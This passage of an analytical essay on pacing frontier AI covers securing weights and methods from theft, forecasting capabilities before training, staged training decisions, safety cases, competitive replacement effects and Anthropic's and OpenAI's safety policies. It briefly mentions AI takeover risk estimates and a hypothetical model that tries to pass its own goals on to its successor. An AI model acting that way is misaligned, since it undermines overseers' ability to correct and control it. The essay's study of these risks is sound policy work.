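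Methods are harder to protect than weights. Weights are files that a company can keep in a few places, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Somebody can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or see it on a colleague's screen, and limiting how fast data leaves a building prevents neither. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing methods and proposes five security levels modelled on the levels for weights.

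A stolen training method is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs data and enough computing power to train a model, rather than just enough computing power to run one. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to states and large companies, and of little use to small criminal groups.

If a company forgoes a training run, there are no weights from it to steal, but thieves can still steal the methods the company already has. Westover (2026) uses this point in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* to argue against blocking only dangerous deployments. If a company's security is poor, others can steal its discoveries and build the dangerous model that it declined to build. Westover wants US companies to slow their research and become secure against attacks by states, but concedes that it might be better to pause only once AI models can help with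 that security work. Companies would then create some of the models that thieves would most want before the defences were ready.

Withholding release helps most with protecting a model's outputs, which others can use to train copies. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the copier's model on coding, hacking or biology tasks. To make copying harder, Anthropic shows users summaries of the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase much of the text the main model writes between tool uses. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the copies' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of July 2026, the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust".

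Staff, outside testers and anyone who gets into their accounts can collect transcripts from a model even when its developer withholds it. The contractors who used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April could have done this. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, closed the access route the same day and found that nobody had accessed the weights, but it could not take back any answers the contractors had already saved.

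## Deciding before capabilities can be measured

A developer can test a finished model before letting staff use it, choosing partners for it or putting it on sale. These tests require a trained model, so the developer has to decide whether to train it without knowing their results. If the tests then reveal a serious danger, the weights already exist and could be stolen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) warned a US government agency that nobody could reliably determine an AI system's capabilities before training it, so a training run might "overshoot" the security prepared for it. MIRI quoted Sam Altman, who had called such predictions a "fun guessing game". Researchers can now forecast some features of a model quite well, but they still find dangerous skills hard to predict.

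### What a scaling law predicts

Pretraining loss is the easiest thing to forecast. For each token of a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

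L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much loss comes from having a finite model and finite data, while α and β set how quickly those two parts shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

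Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the computing power could make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large, which would lower the predicted loss to about 1.86. The average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to about 15.5%.

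A developer can fit such a curve to small training runs and forecast the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. But nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 or 1.86 whether the model can break into a computer network.

### Why loss does not settle what a model can do

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text explains how to attack software or grow viruses. A model could get much better at either task with hardly any change in its average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve, level off or get worse as models grow.

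It is also hard to predict whether a model will be able to complete long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of attacks, while one that does so 95% of the time will complete about 36%. A modest and perhaps predictable gain on each step could therefore make a model dangerous when it had previously failed at almost every attack.

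Two models with nearly the same loss can also perform quite differently on practical tasks, according to research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Another study the paper cites found that only a minority of scaling laws for such tasks extrapolate reliably.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted from the pretraining budget without first predicting loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to make the forecasts, and its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. However, this network uses a model's accuracy from earlier in its training, so it would help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether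 to start one.

At the start, a developer faces the question of how well a model could do after post-training, given a certain amount of computing power for pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using test results from about 7,000 models. For each amount of computing power, they estimated a score that only the best 2% of models should exceed. With 10^24 operations, that score was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

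They then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against models released over the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the score attainable with the same amount of pretraining kept rising, so an older forecast would have been too low.

Zhang and colleagues made these checks on open-weight models, and only within the range of computing power that earlier models had covered. Frontier developers often want to know what will happen with more computing power than anyone has used before. The results are therefore good evidence that a company can predict the capabilities of a model similar to existing ones, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a model at the frontier.

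### Small trial runs

A developer can learn more by training a few small models with the data and methods it plans to use for the large one. It tests each small model and extrapolates from the results to estimate the large model's capabilities. These trial runs are especially useful for comparing datasets, and could show cheaply whether filtering the data is likely to produce a model with narrower capabilities.

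Predictions from small models are less useful when every small model fails completely. If none of them can write a working exploit, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the large model might also fail or might succeed half the time. Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder, because a small model that never succeeds at a task has little to learn from, while a larger one that succeeds occasionally may improve quickly.

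Testers can learn something from partial successes, such as when a model finds a flaw but fails to exploit it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* proposes measures that use the text of an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model. These might show a small model's progress before it can solve the task. But for the most dangerous tasks, someone would have to write down the solutions, and the test materials would need protecting.

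### The Epoch index in November 2026

A forecaster can also extrapolate from the scores of past models without using loss. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about six points a year before September 2024 and about 14 points a year since. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month.

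Epoch AI fitted the newer trend to 13 models, each the best available when it came out. The last was Claude Fable 5, released in June with a score of 162.5. A decision-maker who extended the trend in September would have expected a record-setting model released on 9 November to score about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The chance of a score above 174 would have been about one in twenty.

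Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. This was six points above the trend line, which does not reach 174 until about April 2027. A company that had planned its security around the central forecast would have had a model this capable about five months earlier than it had planned for.

From June to mid-August, no new model beat Fable 5, while the trend line rose by more than two points. Someone watching only the latest releases might have concluded that progress was slowing.

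Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the edge of the prediction interval, so the forecast did not fail outright. Epoch AI changed its scoring method after fitting the trend, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. That makes it unclear whether Fable 5.2 fell inside the interval or just outside it. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. But the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the trend, which does not reach 169 until December. Two records above the trend are better evidence of acceleration than one, but the evidence is still weak.

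A larger error comes from extending a trend that has ended. The six-point trend for earlier models, continued to November 2026, gives a score of about 146, 28 points too low. The scores of those models could not have shown that reasoning models were coming. A prediction interval mainly covers ordinary scatter around a line, so it offers little protection against a new training method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, checked their predictions against later models, and repeated the process as it added more data. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three best. Several other curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth. The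 choice of curve matters more the further ahead a developer has to plan, because a straight line and an exponential that give similar forecasts for the next few months may give very different ones for a model due in two years.

The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. Hacking can be checked the same way, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but most laboratory work with viruses can't. A general index could therefore understate progress in cyberattacks and overstate it in biology.

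A high score also doesn't show how useful a model is in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That is reassuring about dangerous tasks that resemble Epoch AI's research work, but much less so about tasks that resemble competitive programming problems.

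Finally, the index's trend uses release dates, but a model can be stolen well before its release. Security for a given level of capability therefore needs to be ready before the forecast date of its public release.

### A decision in stages

Since no single forecast is good enough, a developer can commit to a new model in stages and look for reasons to stop at each one. The table shows what the developer could learn at each stage and which risk channels the new model would have opened by then.

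| Stage | What the developer can learn | Channels opened by the new model | What could still raise its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Expected loss and a range for general ability | None | The whole training process |
| Small trial runs | Whether the planned data and methods follow the expected curve | Theft of small models, which are worth little | Greater scale and post-training |
| Pretraining with stop points | Whether loss and simpler skills match the forecast | Theft, once a checkpoint is worth taking | The rest of the run and post-training |
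| Tests of checkpoints | What a briefly fine-tuned copy can do | Theft; harmful acts in testing | Post-training and better tools |
| Post-training | Skills close to those of the finished model | Theft; harmful acts in training or testing | More reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing power per answer |

The internal deployment channel stays closed if staff use checkpoints only for testing. The channels through outside users also stay closed, although outside testers may need some access.

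A developer would normally alternate between pretraining and testing checkpoints. Before the run starts, it might decide to pause after using 10%, 30% and 60% of the planned computing power. At each pause, it would fine-tune a copy of the latest checkpoint, test it on dangerous tasks, and compare the results with its forecast. It would continue only if the results were within the range that its security and monitoring could handle.

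The fine-tuning matters because a developer that tested only the raw checkpoint could mistake a lack of post-training for a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the best attainable scores on a test of knowledge but well below them in mathematics and following instructions. Some base models also scored lower than others trained with less computing power.

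Even a good test at a stop point can go out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scored 133.1, R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, and an updated R1 scored 142.0 in May 2025. Further training after pretraining added about nine points in five months, or nearly eight months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year. DeepSeek would have badly underestimated the base model's potential if it had judged it by V3's score.

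A developer therefore needs a margin at each stop point for capabilities that post-training might add, and new tests after large changes to the model or its tools. It also needs a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies prepare one, backed by internal rules strong enough to make staff follow it. The plan would have to specify who can stop the run and what happens to the checkpoints. Stopping after 60% of pretraining still leaves a partly trained model, which a thief with enough computing power could finish training.

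Deciding in stages gives the developer better evidence but loses some of the protection of not training. The developer can cancel a run based on a forecast before any valuable weights exist, but a forecast is the weakest evidence. By the time the developer has strong evidence, there are weights to steal, and some of the tests have created a risk of an accident.

### Westover's argument that safety cases brake too late

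Someone who finds forecasts too weak might instead require a convincing argument about each model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer usually prepares it before a major decision, and an independent party reviews it. Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must make such an argument before deploying a model. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

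Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Relying on the box alone would still be a mistake, Westover argues, partly because it would not account for stolen research.

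AI companies seem to have little ability to slow their progress toward dangerous capabilities. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones those capabilities by a median of only two to three days while other research continues, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. To stop quickly, a company would have to halt much of its research as well as its next large training run.

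The Epoch index gives a rough idea of how early a developer should start preparing for a dangerous capability. Suppose the developer needs six months to get its security ready. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves seven points in that time. If the next model might also land six points above the trend, as Fable 5.2 did, the developer should start 13 points early, or about 11 months before the trend reaches that level. But nobody knows at which score capabilities become dangerous, so this calculation gives the size of the margin but not the score to measure it from.

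Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on hard-to-defend judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover fears that companies would continue dangerous development with official approval, and that regulators could favour some companies over others. The rule could also discourage risky but informative tests, such as hacking challenges, because a company that runs them may find a reason to stop development.

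This objection is even stronger before training. Evidence for a safety case normally comes from testing the system, but the developer of an untrained model has only forecasts and tests of other models. A law that required a complete safety case before training any frontier model would in effect ban training until someone could produce one. If the law instead accepted a case based mostly on forecasts, companies would be relying on the methods that failed to predict reasoning models.

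### Whether stopping early is arbitrary

The opposing view is that stopping before danger has been measured is arbitrary. Any cutoff date or limit on computing power could seem too strict to one person and too lax to another. Amodei wants any government decision to block training to follow a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secret judgements. Westover's preferred stopgaps include banning AI research that uses models made after January 2026, and limiting research to 10% of the computing power companies have at the end of 2026, or to none. No test has shown that danger begins at these points.

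In an August post from the organisation that published Westover's essay, Lifland and colleagues argued for linking limits to risk. They said a constant limit on research computing gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can do more safety work. Risk assessments can also lead to a more precise response. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor could withdraw that model, whereas a general slowdown might leave it in use.

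Yet such a system would require very precise risk forecasts. Lifland and colleagues suppose, as an example, that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Assessors would have to distinguish a company running a 1% monthly risk from one running 2% or 3%. The record of capability forecasts gives no evidence that anyone can do this for a model that does not yet exist.

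In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) treats uncertainty itself as the reason to stop. He imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not make the driver safe, and Häggström now thinks Amodei's proposals amount to slowing to 85. The analogy is persuasive if a catastrophe is close and stopping is safe. Amodei disputes that stopping is safe, because he expects authoritarian governments to continue developing AI.

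An early stop is less arbitrary when it depends on something the developer can measure before training, such as the state of its own defences. Westover cites the Hugging Face attack and the Cathedral break-in as sufficient evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Both incidents show how well companies contained existing models and protected their systems, but not what the next model will be able to do. A developer could decide not to start a training run until its defences would be adequate for a model at the top of the forecast range. In September, that would have meant preparing for a score of 174 instead of 168.

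Such a rule removes the need to prove that a particular future model is dangerous, but the developer must still judge which defences are needed at a given score, and people will disagree about that. Westover is right that a company should start slowing down before it has a case that a specific model is dangerous, but that doesn't mean everyone should stop at a date chosen in advance.

### Two kinds of error

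If a developer trains a model that turns out to be too dangerous for its defences, the harm could include theft of the model or an attack during testing, and improving the defences afterwards might come too late. If the developer declines to train a model that would have been safe, it loses revenue and the public loses whatever the model would have contributed to medicine, science or computer security.

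Stopping by mistake could also make the world less safe. Westover concedes that waiting for a safety case might pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. This could happen if a careful developer lost its lead, or if stopping used up political support needed later, when the danger was greater.

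A simple formula shows how the two costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the model would be too dangerous, M the cost of training it in that case, and F the cost of needlessly stopping a safe one. If stopping really prevents the harm, the developer should stop when:

p > F / (F + M)

If training a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the developer should stop when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the two harms were equal, it should stop only above 50%. People who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether to stop. Someone who fears extinction will consider the harm from training a dangerous model very large, while someone who expects a rival dictatorship to take the lead will also consider the harm from stopping a safe one large.

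The two errors also differ in how easily developers can detect them. A developer that trains a dangerous model may find out from a test or an accident, but one that cancels a safe model has nothing to test. It may keep making the same mistake unless it learns from another company's similar model that it was too cautious.

A delay reduces this problem because it costs less than cancelling the run and gives the developer time to run more trials, test its existing models and try to break its own security. But a developer that starts the run on a fixed date whatever it finds has only postponed the decision.

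## Whether one developer's restraint changes what gets built

When a developer cancels a training run, the replacement effect may offset part of the reduction in harm, or even increase harm overall. Suppose a developer expects its planned model to do 10 units of harm, and cancelling it would make a rival 50 percentage points more likely to build something similar. If the rival's model would do 16 units of harm, the replacement effect adds 8 expected units, so cancelling reduces expected harm by only 2. If the rival is careless and its model would do 30 units, the replacement effect adds 15, so cancelling increases expected harm by 5.

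Often a rival would build its model even if the developer cancelled its own. Cancelling then leaves one dangerous model in the world instead of two, and how much that helps depends on the type of risk. Theft and training accidents become less likely overall, because they could happen at one fewer company. Misuse by the public may hardly fall, because criminals could use the rival's model.

The replacement effect is the strongest objection to forgoing training because that option gives up the most. A developer that withholds a trained model also can't stop a rival from selling a similar one, but it can use its own model to look for security flaws before that happens, and it can release the model if withholding it no longer protects anybody. A developer that never trained the model would need months before it could do either.

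### The argument that abstaining cedes the field

Amodei fears that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories, describes the resulting intense competitive pressure, which discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economics paper, analyses two competing firms that fear a disaster that would harm both. It finds that slowing down is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research is faster and the firms are more patient. Under some conditions, two firms that start out even never stop racing.

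*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what happens if one of three equal labs holds back during the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own losses and gains the full commercial advantage of finishing early. Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that made all three cut almost to zero would lower the risk to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

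Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from an AI Futures Project example, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. With a smaller commercial prize, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Every lab in the calculation also devotes the same 5% of its computing power to safety, so it can't be used to test the claim that a careful company would leave the field to careless ones. Still, an 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be a very large benefit from one company's decision.

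In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Falling behind drove people towards unsafe choices. This suggests that a company that pauses and later tries to catch up may cut corners. But a leader that slows down leaves its rivals less far behind, which could make them more careful.

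### The argument that leaders pull followers along

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and weights to steal.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation for a follower's monthly progress:

follower's progress = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy. With a and δ constant, the follower catches up after:

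(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

If a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan's fuller version of the calculation, in which computing power keeps growing, gives 81%.

The 81% is derived from two judgements by the AI Futures Project and has not been measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports those judgements as a lead of four to eight months and about a year to catch up. In the simpler version, a four-month lead would imply that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

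If copying matters this much, restraint by the leading country achieves far more than restraint by one of three equal labs. In Gan's simulation, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. It falls to 29% when only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, and to 27% when both do. But these reductions assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final milestone. If the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower reaches it too, the risk is 79% even when both pause for 24 months.

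The leader also can't pause for more than 12 months without being overtaken, and how long it can pause depends on the follower's computing power. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The argument is therefore strong for a leader whose rivals have few chips and weak for a company like Anthropic, whose closest American rival has about as much computing power. The wider field is uneven. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

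The timing of a slowdown matters too. In Gan's simulation, some rules, such as a monthly risk limit or a requirement to use older models for research, make the leader safer but raise global risk. These two rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and its systems are highly capable but less well controlled. Guaranteeing minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

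Rivals may also change their plans when a leader slows down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no country is certain to race, and that restraint makes an opponent less likely to race because it changes what the opponent expects to gain. A country that holds back can also try to deter its opponent or negotiate with it. The paper takes no position on how to respond to an opponent that will race regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause between states is more stable when winning brings a smaller advantage and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. That uncertainty becomes harder to maintain as AI systems improve.

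### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several measures would delay advanced AI. Lifland gives figures for two milestones: full automation of AI research by systems that match the best human researchers, and automation of nearly all white-collar work. Dean and Larsen made the estimate for a cap on research computing.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
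|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second | The company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months to the first, 3.5–5 months to the second | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
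| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Starts in January 2027 |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he stresses that those for the 60-to-90-day period come from wide distributions. They depend on how quickly AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has yet been able to observe. The second milestone is probably delayed more because each new generation of AI researchers starts work late and the delays add up. If only one company adopts a measure and a rival reaches the milestone first, the world gains less time than that company loses.

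The company recovers nearly all the time lost to the six-week delay because a pretraining run is only one part of the work. During the delay, researchers keep testing ideas on smaller models, and they can improve existing base models with reinforcement learning. They can also use the chips reserved for the run for other research. When the run starts in January, it uses better methods than it would have in November and so produces a better model. The company mainly loses the few weeks in which its researchers would have had the new model's help. Lifland's estimate of the net loss amounts to 5–7% of the six weeks.

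A cap on research computing slows experiments. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Capabilities research here means anything that improves capabilities, including experiments, training, preparing data and the AI assistants that help with these. Capping it at 15% of the company's computing power would leave less than a quarter of the computing that research now uses.

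Tadepalli's formula for research progress, which combines labour and computing power, gives a rough idea of how much a cap would slow research. If research labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52% of its former speed. But AI labour runs on the same chips, so a cap slows progress more when AI does more of the research. If AI did all of it and its labour shrank in proportion, progress would fall to about 23%.

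Dean and Larsen expect that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Lifland and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule, under which companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

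Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theory in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The theory assumes that finding better algorithms requires ever more computing power for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Barnett is sceptical that caps on computing power alone would slow progress enough. However, the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, so a fixed cap could hold back more of them over time.

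Companies might also find ways around a cap. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. For instance, a company could label an experiment as safety research even though it also improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen's broad definition is meant to prevent this, but they admit that it leaves many edge cases.

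### Whether the leader can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that slowing frontier AI development is a good idea for safety and argues that the United States could do so without unacceptable harm to its national security. Parrack considers the American lead of a few months in research much less important than the country's lead in computing power, which the essay puts at about nine to one.

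A leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the US lab would work about 1.9 times as fast if both labs' models were equally capable. It could then match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

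The same lead would let the United States run far more AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China spends half a unit on research. If a US lab spends the same amount, the United States has 8.5 units left for other work and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models matched American ones, the United States could run several AI defenders for every attacker.

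Developers may also gain less from racing than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided these delays. A research lead is unreliable if China could erase it by stealing weights or methods, so time spent on security uses up some of the lead but also protects it.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China could pool its computing power while US companies couldn't, export controls on chips could break down, or the United States could lose its lead by accident. The first seems serious, since four Chinese labs of the size Parrack describes would together have more computing power than one leading US lab. The argument also works much better for a country worried about losing to China than for a company worried about losing to a less careful American firm.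 A US government could slow all its labs and still rely on the nation's chips for defence, but Anthropic can't direct how OpenAI's chips are used.

Leicht shares part of this confidence. He thinks the lead is large enough that both Congress and the executive branch might soon be willing to restrain AI without a deal with China. But he distinguishes pacing, adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, from the kind of pause he considers a blunder. He would combine limits on inputs, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. If nobody prepares such tools, he expects alarmed politicians to use cruder ones, such as shutting down a lab or two.

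A pause could also create the overhang that worries Carlsmith. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting the computing power used for training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up. Lifting the restriction gradually would reduce that danger. But even a steady slowdown causes less delay when stocks of chips keep growing. In the third of Gan's papers, a lab that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late, but it would finish 7.5 months late if its computing power had stopped growing.

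### Paying for safety without falling behind

A developer could avoid much of the replacement effect by taking computing power for safety from its customers instead of from its capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two options for a lab that initially spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. If customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, the safety share can rise to nearly 15% without delaying any capability. Doing more of this safety work early lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. The best rule Gan tested, which could also cut capability research, lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

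Slowing research can harm customers more than it first appears, because it delays the point at which the lab finishes developing AI and gives them its research chips. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all computing power by then, Gan finds that taking the extra safety computing from them now does less harm. If they could use less, the lab should also slow its research. A lab that already uses more than 64% of its computing for research should slow down too, because cutting a large research share causes less delay. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures it should get part of its extra safety computing by slowing research.

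These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan set that productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is again an AI Futures Project judgement, originally about a different policy. The calculation also leaves out prices, so in the calculation a lab that serves its customers less loses no revenue. A real company that did this would have less money for chips and could fall behind its rivals even without slowing its research.

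## Which stage company policies and laws control

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 largely because of the replacement effect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that under the original 2023 policy the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

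Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What would make a company stop

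The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy contains two commitments to delay development and deployment, both concerning models that cross a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects them to, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

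If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. These include a close race with one careless rival, which is probably the most likely case.

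On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. Neither required Anthropic to stop, because a delay also depends on what its rivals are doing.

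Anthropic's recent restraint therefore seems to go beyond its written commitments. Amodei calls the steps he announced in November, including the pretraining delay, "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic could end that delay, or its pause on general releases, without breaking either commitment.

For internal deployment, Anthropic mostly promises to publish its analysis of the risks. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its August 2026 risk report describes a review before internal deployment. If it decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but staff may keep using the model during that time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case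 relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. Under this policy, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI can therefore continue developing a model under suitable security even if the model is too dangerous to deploy.

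OpenAI left room for an exception to its commitments when it revised the framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would not release anything above "medium" risk. One careless developer could therefore weaken both companies' rules by giving OpenAI grounds to release a model and keeping Anthropic's second commitment from applying.

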